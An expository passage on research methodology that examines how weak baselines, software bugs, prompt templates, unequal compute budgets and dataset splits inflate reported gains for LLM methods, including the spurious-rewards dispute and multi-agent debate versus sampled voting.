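Schaeffer and colleagues then ran a large search on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They tried each sampling rule at 31 temperatures and, for every rule except basic sampling, with six values of its own setting. To estimate the best score each rule would reach after N trials, they drew N combinations of settings at random from its results, kept the best score, and averaged this over 150 such draws. They did this for every N from 1 to 100. At equal N, min-p was largely indistinguishable from the other rules.

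Min-p's inventors replied that Schaeffer and colleagues had used a prompt format meant only for Llama models. Rerunning the search with the standard format changed little, although min-p came out ahead on 2 of 12 models. The search covered only one benchmark because it took a lot of compute, and min-p might still help on open-ended writing. But in the inventors' own data, human raters did not consistently prefer min-p either. A sign of unequal tuning is that a paper lists the range of settings it searched for its own method but lists only "default", or nothing, for the baseline.

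Bugs are the hardest cause to see from outside, because the baseline runs without an error message and just scores lower. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced a series of claimed gains to two bugs. The standard way to train a reasoning model has two stages. First, in supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions. Then, in reinforcement learning, it produces its own solutions, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Several papers had proposed mixing the two stages and reported better results than with the standard sequence.

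The more damaging bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. When a batch of examples is too large for a computer's memory, the software splits it into pieces, computes from each piece how the model's parameters should change, and adds up the results before updating the parameters. In one memory-saving mode, DeepSpeed used only the first piece. The other bug was that some programs averaged the error within each piece and then averaged those averages, so a word in a short piece counted for more than a word in a long one.

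The bugs affected the baseline but mostly did not affect the new methods, whose developers had built them with other software. Fixing both bugs raised the average score of supervised fine-tuning on six benchmarks from 48.3 to 54.0, close to the 53.8 that an independent program gave. Most of the increase came from the DeepSpeed fix. One of the mixed-training papers instead used a learning rate ten times lower than the others did and a larger batch size. With the usual settings, its baseline rose from 48.3 to 53.8 and the new method's lead shrank from 7.6 points to 2.1.

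With the baseline repaired, the standard two-stage sequence averaged 57.0 on mathematics, 3.8 points more than the best published score for a mixed method. On Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, it led by 22.2 points, though the runner-up there had used a different chat template. On science and general-knowledge questions, however, one mixed method scored 62.5 against 59.9 for the standard sequence. Limozin and colleagues point out that nobody has tried a mixed stage after a properly trained first stage, where it might still help. Their result refutes the published comparisons but does not show that mixing is useless.

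A reader can detect such a bug only if the baseline scores lower than the same method does elsewhere, or if its score changes when someone reruns it in a second program. Authors can check for this themselves, and doing so would have found both bugs.

### The 2025 dispute over reinforcement learning

Almost every cause described so far came up in a public argument in 2025. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 even when the reward did not depend on whether the answer was right. Random rewards added 21.4 points to the model's score, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other papers at about that time reported large gains from a single training example or from rewarding a model for its own confidence.

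Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven of these papers in an essay the same year. They compared each paper's score for the model before training with scores published by the model's makers or independent testers. In most of the seven, the paper's starting score was much lower than the published one. *Spurious Rewards* reported a starting score of about 49% on MATH-500, while Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3% for the same untrained model. In several cases, even the trained model scored below the published result for the untrained one. Chandak and colleagues suspected that the prompt format, parser, temperature, token limit and absence of worked examples had lowered the starting scores. If so, the training had mainly taught the models to suit the test's format, and better settings could have produced the same gain without training.

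A commenter raised two objections. The first was that 49% looked plausible, since the model's developers had reported only 55.4% on MATH. The essay's reply was that the 55.4% was for the full MATH test, not the 500-problem subset, and that two other papers had measured 63.6% and 64.8% on the subset.

The second, more serious objection was that the essay compared a trained model's score from one evaluation setup with an untrained model's score from another. A better setup might add 15 points to both scores, leaving the gain from training as large as before. The only way to find out was to test both models in the same setup. The authors agreed that this would be ideal but said that, as far as they knew, none of the papers had released its trained checkpoints, the saved parameters needed to run the test. They asked researchers to release checkpoints and every individual model reply with future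 papers.

The two sides ended close together. The commenter first read the essay as saying that the papers' results were probably wrong, but later proposed a weaker reading, that the papers gave too little evidence to be confident in their conclusions. The essay's summary similarly says that the size of the improvement is unclear in most of the papers. This narrower conclusion follows from the low starting scores alone. Supporting the stronger claim, that training had achieved nothing, would have required the checkpoints.

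### What later tests found

Some evidence on the commenter's question already existed for other models. Hochlehnert and colleagues had used the same setup to evaluate the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B and three released models that other teams had trained from it by reinforcement learning with correct rewards. On MATH-500, the original model scored 64.3% and the trained ones scored between 76.5% and 79.4%. The gains were therefore still 12 to 15 points when the starting score was measured fairly, though the instruction-tuned version from Qwen's own makers scored higher, at 82.9%. For models that had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger one, most of the reported gains from further reinforcement learning were too small to distinguish from chance.

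The template measurements by Wu, Zhang and colleagues explain much of the disagreement about the starting point. The table shows the scores they measured for untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, alongside the two figures from the dispute.

| Evaluation setup for the untrained model | Score on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Chat template, average of 16 sampled answers | 48.8% |
| Starting score in *Spurious Rewards* | about 49% |
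| Chat template, greedy pass | 50.6% |
| Score that the essay used for comparison | 64.3% |
| No template, average of 16 sampled answers | 68.5% |
| No template, greedy pass | 72.2% |

Training on random rewards added 21.4 points to the starting score of about 49%, bringing it to roughly 70%, which is about what the untrained model scores without the template. Wu, Zhang and colleagues concluded that the apparent gains largely reflect adaptation to the template. Shao and colleagues later described, in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a "spurious" prompt that improved the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. If that figure means percentage points, as in the rest of their work, changing the prompt raised the score nearly as much as training on random rewards did.

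Correct rewards did better, raising the score by 29.1 points from 49% to about 78%, which is above every untrained score in the table. Wu, Zhang and colleagues also generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in any training data. On these, only correct rewards produced steady improvement beyond what the untrained model could do.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, which appeared at ICLR in 2026, asked when the surprising methods work at all. They proposed that a model has to be good at the task already, and they measured this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers to a problem is correct. If c of n sampled answers are correct, the estimate for one problem is

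pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the n are all wrong. The overall figure is the average over all problems.

One study trained a Qwen and a Llama model with correct, random and deliberately wrong rewards on mathematics and on logic puzzles. Correct rewards raised both models' scores on every test. Random rewards helped mostly where pass@k was already high. On MATH-500 they raised the Qwen model from 40.8% to 57.5% and lowered the Llama model from 32.5% to 26.8%. On BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks on which neither model was strong, correct rewards raised the Qwen model from 45.2% to 62.7%, while random rewards lowered it to 32.7%.

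This study may have the same weakness as the papers it tests. Its Qwen model is the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, and its starting score of 40.8% on MATH-500 is close to the 40.0% that Wu, Zhang and colleagues measured with the chat template. Without the template they measured 67.6%, and Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6%. The model trained on random rewards scored 57.5%, which is lower than both of those results. The commenter's objection applies here too, since a better setup might have raised the trained models' scores. The contrast between correct and random rewards is more reliable than the size of either gain, because both trained models used the same setup.

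Why random rewards help is still an open question. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, lists three competing explanations. The training procedure may amplify habits the model already has, such as reasoning in computer code. The model may have seen the test problems during its original training (contamination). Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time. Finally, the model may be strong enough at mathematics that any training brings out its ability. The studies behind these explanations used different prompts, models and training details, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

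Lyu later ran the kind of test the commenter wanted by re-scoring stored replies from released checkpoints. The results confirmed that a parser can create most of a reported gain on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics. On mathematics problems with free-form answers, both the untrained and the trained models boxed nearly all their readable answers, and parsers that read the box added almost nothing to the measured gain. The essay's suspicion about parsers therefore holds only for some tests, and the template better explains the low starting scores on MATH-500.

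### An audit of LLM methods for text graphs

The reinforcement learning papers compared a model with its own earlier version, but most papers compare a new method with different, older ones. *Big Claims, Small Margins* (Podstawski, 2026) tested what happens to claims of improvement when the older methods are properly tuned. It studied text graphs, which are networks in which every node has a text. In a typical task, the nodes are research papers linked by citations, and a method must predict each paper's topic. Many recent methods use LLMs for this and report the best accuracy yet.

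Podstawski took 24 tasks from three studies and ran four low-compute baselines on the same data splits. Each baseline got 50 tuning trials, and Podstawski used only validation data to choose which one to keep. The most successful baseline was Correct and Smooth, which starts with a linear classifier on word counts. It then uses the classifier's errors on labelled nodes to spread corrections along links to their neighbours. Finally, it smooths the predictions so that linked nodes tend to get similar labels.

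Podstawski compared each baseline with the highest average score that the original study reported for any LLM-based method on that task. The median gap is how many points the LLM-based method was typically ahead by. Two of the 24 tasks came from a paper that did not report variation between runs, so a significance test is possible on only 22.

| Cheap baseline | Median gap | Tasks where the baseline was within 3 points or ahead (of 24) | Tasks where the LLM-based method was significantly better (of 22) |
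|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts with a linear classifier, no links | 5.5 points | 3 | 17 |
| Word counts of a node and its neighbours, linear classifier | 3.0 points | 12 | 16 |
| Correct and Smooth | 2.3 points | 15 | 12 |
| Text embeddings with a small neural network, no links | 2.8 points | 12 | 10 |

On 12 of the 22 testable tasks, the published gain over Correct and Smooth stayed significant. These include both tasks built from Reddit, where the best LLM-based method was more than ten points ahead. On one task from Amazon, Correct and Smooth was significantly better, at 55.9% against 52.3%. The remaining nine tasks showed no significant difference, but this doesn't establish that the methods are equally good, since some of the comparisons rest on only four runs.

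The comparison disadvantages the baselines in one respect, because Podstawski reported one named version of each kind of baseline on every task but used the highest LLM-based result that the original study had reported on the test data. Podstawski adopted this one-version rule only after seeing interim results. A method that takes little compute and comes within 2.3 points under these conditions is a serious competitor for many uses. However, Podstawski did not rerun the LLM-based methods, and different search ranges or more than 50 trials might have changed the baselines' scores.

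Podstawski also read the code that researchers had released with their papers and found several errors that can distort baselines. The most striking involved Cora, a standard dataset of research papers. One team had reported that models using only the text classified under 30% of the papers correctly, and concluded that the citation links were what mattered. Their code took the texts from one file and the labels from another that listed the papers in a different order. The two lists of labels agreed at only 18.4% of positions, so most texts had the wrong label. Podstawski reconstructed the error and trained a linear classifier on word counts. It scored 29.1% with the mismatched labels, about the same as always guessing the most common topic (30.4%), and 80.9% with the correct ones. Outsiders can't be sure that this code produced the published numbers. A text baseline that does no better than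 a fixed answer is a warning sign, because papers on different topics use different words.

Several programs selected settings on the test data. One tried a grid of training settings and kept whichever had the highest average test accuracy over ten runs, which gives the method an advantage it wouldn't have on new data. Podstawski repeated the procedure with three ordinary models on five datasets, and it raised accuracy by 0.30 points on average and by 0.91 at most. That is small beside a median gap of two or three points, but it could decide a close comparison, and the effect on the full LLM-based method may differ. The error can also favour a baseline. Another released program used test accuracy to choose saved model versions only for the baselines. Signs of either error are a program that uses the test score to decide anything, or a paper that reports "best" results without naming the data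 used to identify them.

The audit also found copied numbers. In one 2026 paper, all 32 baseline scores in a block of results were identical to those in a 2024 paper. The later authors wrote that they had adopted the earlier paper's settings, but Podstawski found no statement that they had also taken its numbers. Such copying is risky in this field because published scores for the same method can differ widely. For GraphGPT on the same split of a medical citation dataset, one paper reports 94.23% accuracy and another 81.76%. Their configurations probably differed, for instance in how they turned text into numbers, so either score could be right for its own setup but wrong as a baseline in another paper. To spot copying, readers can look for scores that match an earlier paper's to the last digit, and for baseline rows that lack the run counts and error ranges given for the new method.

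## Giving both sides the same resources

With a repaired parser and a few worked examples, the plain prompt in the invented example gets 420 of the 500 sentences right (84%), against 430 (86%) for the summary checker. The checker still uses much more computation. Its three agents write six replies per sentence and read one another's messages, while the plain prompt produces a single greedy reply. Some of the remaining lead may come from the extra replies alone.

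### What extra replies buy

The easiest way to use more computation with a plain prompt is a sampled vote, also called self-consistency, which samples several answers at random and keeps the most common one. Suppose each reply to a yes-or-no question is right 70% of the time and the replies are independent. The majority answer is then right 78% of the time with three replies and 90% with nine, because wrong replies are usually outvoted. If each reply were right only 40% of the time, voting would lower accuracy, to 35% with three replies.

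Replies from one model are far from independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, expresses the loss as an effective number of votes:

effective votes = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

where K is the number of replies and ρ is the correlation between one reply being right and another being right. The formula is exact for averages and only a rough guide for votes. In an experiment with a small model, 16 replies had a correlation of 0.49, which makes them worth about two independent ones.

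Voting also has little left to correct when a model is nearly always right. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested it on two Gemini 2.5 models. On MATH-500, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 98% with one reply to 99.6% with 15, using about 15 times as many tokens. On 250 questions that combine facts from several documents, the smaller model gained 0.4 points from 20 replies, or one more correct answer. The study is small, and it used a second model call instead of a simple count to pick the answer. Still, voting will often add little on an easy benchmark, and a more elaborate method has equally little room to improve there.

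To find what a method itself adds, researchers can split its gain over a greedy pass into two parts:

method − greedy pass = (matched-budget baseline − greedy pass) + (method − matched-budget baseline)

A matched budget means that both sides may use the same stated amount of some resource. The total gain can then be split into the part that comes from extra computation and the part that the method adds. When the method is discussion among agents, the ideal baseline is the best possible use of the same budget without discussion. Researchers can't run every candidate, so they usually use a vote over sampled answers instead.

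Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this split to results that Choi and colleagues published in 2025 for 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A single run averaged 67.0%, a debate among five agents averaged 71.5%, and a vote on the five agents' first answers, given before they read one another's, averaged 74.7%. The debate's 4.5-point gain over a single run combined a gain of about 7.6 points from voting with a loss of about 3.1 points from discussion. One arithmetic test accounts for roughly half of that loss, and the debate beat the vote in 6 of the 14 combinations.

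### How many samples cost as much as a debate

A sampled vote needs a size, and counting the agents' replies understates it, because agents also spend tokens on reading. Let K agents debate for T rounds, and let each agent read the other agents' latest messages from the second round on. The number of independent samples that uses as many tokens is

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

where r is the reply's share of the tokens in one sample, that is, reply tokens divided by prompt and reply tokens together. The first term counts the replies and the second counts the messages read.

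Suppose that in the invented example each prompt and each reply takes 400 tokens, so one sample uses 800 tokens and r = 0.5. Three agents over two rounds write six replies, which use 4,800 tokens with their prompts. In the second round, each agent also reads two 400-token messages, which adds 2,400 tokens in total. This makes 7,200 tokens, or nine samples, which matches the formula: 6 + 1 × 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 9.

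The second term grows quickly. Five agents over three rounds need 15 + 40r samples, or 35 if r is again 0.5. If every agent rereads the whole discussion in each round, this term grows with the square of the number of rounds. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi advises measuring r from the logged text, because a provider's token counts can omit prompt text cached from an earlier call.

Suppose the colleague runs the repaired prompt nine times per sentence and takes the majority vote, which gets 425 sentences right (85%). The summary checker's original five-point lead then breaks down into three points from repairing the prompt, one from the extra samples, and one that may come from the tool itself. That last point is five sentences, which could easily be luck. It could also come from the tool's classifier, which learned from labelled sentences, rather than the discussion.

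### Six resources and the directional rule

Two methods that use the same number of tokens can still differ in price and response time. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi asks authors to record six resources for both sides and compare each one separately, since seconds and dollars can't sensibly be added. An unmeasured resource is left blank rather than counted as zero. The values in the last two columns of the table are invented, and the prices assume that a reply token costs five times as much as a prompt token.

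| Resource | What to count | Three-agent checker | Nine-sample vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking tokens | Tokens the model writes as reasoning before its answer, over all calls | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Total tokens | All prompt and reply tokens, including repeated instructions and messages read | 7,200 | 7,200 |
| Money | The provider's charge | Price of 16,800 prompt tokens | Price of 21,600 prompt tokens |
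| Time | The sum of all call times, or the elapsed time when calls run in parallel | Two replies, one after the other | One reply, if all nine run at once |
| Samples | Independent answers, counted separately from calls | 3 (in 6 calls) | 9 (in 9 calls) |
| Tool calls | Searches, code runs and checks by outside programs | 0 | 0 |

No baseline can match a method on all six, so authors have to choose which resources to match. They need to do this before they see any scores, or they could pick the resource that flatters their method. A directional rule then determines what the comparison can show:

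- A gain counts only against a baseline that used at least as much of every declared resource.
- Any baseline that used no more and scored at least as well rules a gain out.
- Every other result leaves the question open.

The rule is lopsided because a baseline's score is only a lower bound on what its budget can achieve. If a baseline ties with the method using fewer tokens, the best baseline at the full budget must do at least as well, so the method has added nothing. But if the same baseline loses, the extra tokens might have closed the gap.

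The checker's one-point lead over the nine-sample vote counts when the two are compared on total tokens or money, because the vote used as many tokens and cost more. It doesn't count on elapsed time, because the vote finishes sooner and could have used the spare time for longer reasoning. If the colleague had run only three samples and scored 85%, the result would have settled nothing, since three samples use 2,400 tokens and the checker uses 7,200. If those three samples had scored 86%, they would have ruled out a gain. Even where the lead counts, it is only a lead over the vote, and a single reply with a much longer chain of reasoning could still do better than the vote.

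The developers of a debate method can run one version of this test with no new model calls, by taking a vote on the agents' first-round answers already in their logs. This vote always uses less compute than the full debate. If it scores as well as the debate, discussion can't be credited with a gain under the rule.

Tool calls are easy to overlook when matching resources. In one published comparison that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined, a hand-built multi-agent system with specialised tools scored 96.5%, while a five-sample vote without those tools scored 57.0%. The tools probably explain more of this gap than the agents do, but only testing a single agent with the same tools would show whether that is true.

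### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected results for 516 multi-agent configurations from nine published studies. Five of the studies report both a greedy pass and a sampled vote for the same task and model, which gives 318 pairs of comparisons. The multi-agent method beat the greedy pass in 123 of them, but in 53 of those 123 (43%) it did not beat the sampled vote.

Only 15 of the 53 leads that vanished had initially been larger than chance would readily produce, under an assumption about how often two methods fail on the same questions. The other 70 leads survived the stronger baseline, but many of the votes had no measured budget, so a surviving lead does not yet count as a gain under the directional rule.

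The rule excludes a gain in 356 of the 516 configurations (69%), because a baseline that used no more of a known resource scored at least as well as the multi-agent method. In more than half of these, a single greedy pass did so. The multi-agent method was ahead at an equal limit or a lower cost in 51 configurations (10%), and the other 109 (21%) were undecided. On average, the multi-agent methods scored 4.2 points lower than sampled or budget-matched baselines.

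These percentages describe only nine studies. Six of them set out to check multi-agent claims sceptically, one supplies 180 of the 516 configurations, and another reports the best of several scores for its baselines, which favours the baselines. The author chose the first five studies without a systematic search. Still, the audit shows that replacing a greedy-pass baseline with a vote changes the verdict often enough that a comparison with a greedy pass alone can't support a claim about agents.

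### A debate against a sampled vote

Because the audit compares studies that differ in many ways at once, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran every method on the same 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test with up to ten options, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. In the debate, five copies of the model discussed each question for three rounds. In a mixture-of-agents, several copies answer, other copies read those answers and write improved ones, and a final call combines the improved answers.

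| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy pass | 40.8% | 1,172 |
| Mixture-of-agents | 50.8% | 13,409 |
| Debate | 56.7% | 19,571 |
| Vote over 16 samples | 58.1% | 13,982 |

A paper that compared the debate only with the greedy pass could have claimed a gain of nearly 16 points. But the vote scored 1.5 points more than the debate and used fewer tokens. The uncertainty interval runs from a 6.5-point advantage for the vote to a 3.5-point advantage for the debate, so the two may be equally good, but the debate is unlikely to have a large advantage. The mixture-of-agents was clearly worse than a vote given the same resources.

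The greedy pass also lost answers to the kind of fault that a repaired parser fixes. It returned no readable answer on 16% of the questions, compared with 7% of the replies in the vote and 4% of those in the debate, and each unreadable greedy reply counted as a wrong answer. A vote can still produce an answer when one of its replies is unreadable, so part of the gap between one reply and many comes from lost answers rather than better reasoning.

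The debate characteristically failed by ending in agreement on a wrong answer. All five agents settled on the same wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent replies. Agents that all see the same question cannot give each other new evidence, so their messages can help only by prompting further computation, and here they also spread mistakes.

Discussion could add information if each agent held evidence that the others lacked. A second test used 200 invented problems in which five agents had to choose among four candidates. All five saw four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate, and each saw two of the six criteria that favoured the right one. Debate chose correctly 18.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a vote over 30 replies that used nearly the same number of tokens. But random guessing would score 25%, and one copy of the model with all the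 evidence scored 92.5% in a single pass with 777 tokens. The debating agents mentioned about 63% of the private criteria in their first messages, but every agent mentioned all of its own in only 6% of the problems.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi says several agents might also help when an outside program can reject bad changes or when different models make different mistakes. In either case, the baseline needs the same advantage, such as a vote over the same mix of models. The invented summary checker has neither advantage, since its three agents use one model and read the same sentence and document.

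### Equal thinking tokens and equal computing time

Two other studies from 2026 matched budgets and reached opposite conclusions. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, capped thinking tokens. A single agent could use the whole cap in one call, while a multi-agent method had to divide it among its agents. They tested five multi-agent designs with four reasoning models on two sets of multi-step questions. In the sequential design, a planner splits the question into steps, one agent works on each step, and a last call combines the results. The table gives average accuracy across all models and datasets.

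| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential agents | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The single agent scored higher than debate on average at every token cap except the lowest, where the models had too few tokens to reason usefully. Debate nearly matched it at the highest caps. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception on the harder dataset, where debate scored 47.0% and the single agent 41.9% at a cap of 5,000 tokens.

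The cap limited how much a model could think but did not force it to use the full allowance. On the harder dataset with a cap of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote between 217 and 286 thinking tokens on average as a single agent, depending on which system had got the question right, and about twice as many in the sequential design. Under the directional rule, the single agent's wins are more convincing because it used fewer thinking tokens. The rule also means that the debate's lead with Gemini 2.5 Pro is not an established gain if the single agent stopped early there too. Tran and Kiela tried a prompt that encourages the single agent to analyse the question at more length, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then reached 45.5% at that cap, closing most of the gap to the debate's score.

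The sequential multi-agent design also clearly beat the single agent when 70% of the context's tokens were replaced by random ones, but the single agent was ahead when 30% were replaced. Dividing the work may therefore help when a single chain of reasoning cannot separate useful text from noise.

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, found that multi-agent methods outperformed a vote over sampled replies on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions with Llama 3.1 70B. A single reply scored 64.3%. When each method could use up to about 20 times the computation of one reply, the best vote scored 68.7%, the best debate 70.0% and the best mixture-of-agents 71.4%. The ranking was broadly similar on a second benchmark. The researchers recommend the vote for budgets of up to about three replies.

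Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. The first is how they define an equal budget. Wunderlich and colleagues estimated computing time from formulas for a particular set of chips, by which writing a token takes about 12 times as long as reading one. Agents in a debate read a great deal, so a budget measured in time favors them more than one measured in tokens. By the same formulas, the invented checker's 7,200 tokens would take as long as about six samples instead of nine, so the checker would have to beat a smaller vote. The definition also mattered in the MMLU-Pro experiment with the small Llama model. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counted only the tokens that the models wrote, the debate went from 1.5 points behind to 0.2 points ahead.

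The models also differ. Llama 3.1 was not trained to reason at length before answering, so a single agent had no good way to use a larger budget for longer reasoning. When it revised its own answer, it scored lower than it did with a single reply. The reasoning models that Tran and Kiela used can put the whole budget into one long chain of reasoning, which is the baseline that multiple agents most often failed to beat.

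The leads may also be partly luck. Wunderlich and colleagues tested 34 configurations and compared the best of each kind on the same questions they had used to pick them, which tends to overstate their quality (the winner's curse). Debate and mixture-of-agents each have two settings to vary, while the vote has one. Each score is uncertain by about three points either way, which is as large as the leads. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classifies both leads as undecided because the study compared methods at roughly similar cost and did not match the budget question by question.

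No study has tested these explanations against each other. A team could do so by running the same debate and the same votes on one reasoning model and one older model, then comparing debate with voting at equal tokens, equal money and equal time. For now, whether agents beat a vote seems to depend on whether the user is short of tokens, money or time.

### Simple baselines for code evolution

Matched budgets also matter in code evolution, where an LLM writes a program, a checker scores it, and the LLM then rewrites or combines earlier programs over many generations. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve used this approach in 2025 to improve several known results in mathematics. Such systems have many parts, including mixtures of several LLMs and rules for choosing which programs to build on. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested whether these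 parts improve results enough to justify including them.

They wrote two baselines. Independent sampling asks an LLM for a solution many times, runs every program and keeps the best. Sequential sampling does the same in batches, and adds a random selection of the earlier programs that ran without errors to the next prompt. Neither baseline favours higher-scoring programs when building the next prompt.

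The first test covered nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, such as packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. AlphaEvolve is not public, so the main comparison was with ShinkaEvolve, an open system from Sakana AI. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four problems, probably with a much smaller budget.

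The comparison is close to fair. One author works at Sakana AI, and ShinkaEvolve's lead developer helped with the runs, so poor setup probably doesn't explain its scores. But ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem because of the expense, and a second run might have changed some results. It also used a mix of strong and cheap Gemini models, while the baselines used only the strongest.

The way experts had stated a problem mattered more than the search method. On one inequality, where lower values are better, AlphaEvolve had improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Both baselines and ShinkaEvolve also reached 0.3521. The team then restated the problem so that the programs could more easily search a larger class of functions. With the same 20-dollar budget, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

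Hints in the prompt had a similar effect. In the circle problem, independent sampling first reached 2.632. With a prompt that included a function for finding the largest radii for given centres, it reached 2.63598 after 1,000 programs, the same as ShinkaEvolve. Both sides should therefore get the same expert knowledge, which a count of tokens or dollars does not include. If a team improves the problem statement for its own method but not for the baseline, it will credit its search method with gains that came from expert knowledge.

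The second test limited each method to 24 hours on the same hardware for each of ten machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, on six. Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE on only three, so building on earlier programs did help here, even with a simple rule for choosing them.

In the third test, the programs were agent designs, which are sequences of LLM calls that answer questions from AIME, a mathematics competition. Trying one design typically costs between one and ten dollars, so the limiting resource was the number of designs each method could try. One code evolution system tried up to 90 designs, another tried about 60, and independent sampling tried 50. The team selected each method's best design using the 2024 questions as validation data, then tested it on the 2025 questions. For comparison, they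 also ran plain majority votes over five and ten replies.

The majority votes outperformed the automatically chosen designs. Every automatically chosen design scored more than ten points lower on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 questions, while the votes scored about five points lower. The 2025 questions were probably harder, which would explain the votes' drop but not the designs' additional drop. The designs had overfitted to a small validation set. Researchers usually score a design on about 100 answers, including repeats of the same questions, and such a score varies a lot from one run to the next. When they choose among dozens of designs, the highest score is often due to luck. When Gideoni and colleagues scored the chosen designs again with ten runs per question, the validation results were lower than the search had reported.

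Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated choosing the best of 20 designs on 100 questions when none was truly better than the baseline. A naive comparison falsely showed a gain in 24.6% of trials, while a nested comparison, which keeps selection separate from testing, did so in 2.0%. The search also raised total computation to 5.8 times that of the final test. A budget that omits the search understates the computation the method needs, much as unequal tuning trials do.

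Scoring every design many times would take too much compute. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the typical error to half a point would take more than 60 runs per AIME question. They instead recommend a cascade, which screens all designs on a few answers and rescores only the promising ones on many more. For the final result, they want at least 300 scored answers per method. With the cascade, independent sampling found a better design whose improvement carried over to the 2025 questions. It performed about as well as the ten-sample majority vote, which needed no search.

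## Splitting the data within and across datasets

In the invented example, the summary checker gets 86% of the 500 test sentences right, and a nine-sample vote with the repaired prompt gets 85%. The developers trained the checker's classifier on labelled sentences from the same dataset as the test sentences. Suppose the colleague runs both methods on a second dataset that nobody used to develop either one. The checker falls to 74% and the vote to 83%, so the vote now leads by nine points.

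### What each split can support

In a within-dataset split, researchers divide one dataset into training and test items, usually at random. No item is in both parts, but the same people labelled both, the texts came from the same sources, and often the same program generated them. A good score supports the claim that the method works on similar data.

In an across-dataset split, the test items come from a dataset that the researchers did not use for training or tuning. A good score supports the claim that the method works on data from other sources, at least those that resemble the test dataset. If researchers pool ten datasets and then draw the test items at random, the split is still within-dataset, because the training data contains similar items from the same datasets.

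A fall in score on a new dataset has two possible causes. The method may have learned something peculiar to its training data, or the new dataset may simply be harder. Researchers can separate them by scoring the method twice on the new dataset D:

gap(D) = score on D after training that included other items from D − score on D after training without D

Both terms use the same test items, so the difficulty of D cancels. In the invented example, the colleague could retrain the checker's classifier on some labelled sentences from the second dataset and test the checker on the rest. If it got 84% of them right, ten points of its original shortfall would come from unfamiliarity and two from difficulty.

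The vote provides some evidence with less work. It has no trained classifier, so its two-point fall suggests that the second dataset is only slightly harder, though its prompt contains a few worked examples from the first dataset, which might explain part of the fall. The most likely cause of the checker's drop in accuracy is therefore its classifier. To test this, the colleague could replace the classifier with a majority vote of the three agents and see whether accuracy on the second dataset recovers.

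### How a shortcut arises

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in one dataset for reasons unrelated to the task. Shortcuts arise most easily when every item in a dataset has the same label. Suppose the developers in the invented example had instead built their training data from 1,000 sentences from newspaper summaries, all supported, and 1,000 sentences from an old summarising program, all unsupported. A classifier could label every sentence correctly by recognising newspaper style. It would also score 100% on test sentences from the same two sources, but it would miss every error in a newspaper summary.

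Text length is a well-known shortcut in AI-text detection, the task of telling whether a person or an LLM wrote a text. LLMs tend to give longer answers than people do, so a classifier can do well by counting words. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, removed this shortcut by pairing each human answer with an LLM answer whose word count was within 20% of it, but such matching only removes shortcuts that researchers have thought of.

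Studies of detectors usually report AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple meaning. Take one item at random from those the detector should flag and one from those it should not. The AUC is the probability that the detector gives the first item the higher score, with ties counting as half:

AUC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½ P(s₊ = s₋)

where s₊ is the score of the item to flag and s₋ the score of the other. If three items to flag score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless items score 0.6 and 0.2, there are six pairs. The detector orders five of them correctly, so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUC does not depend on the threshold above which the detector flags an item.

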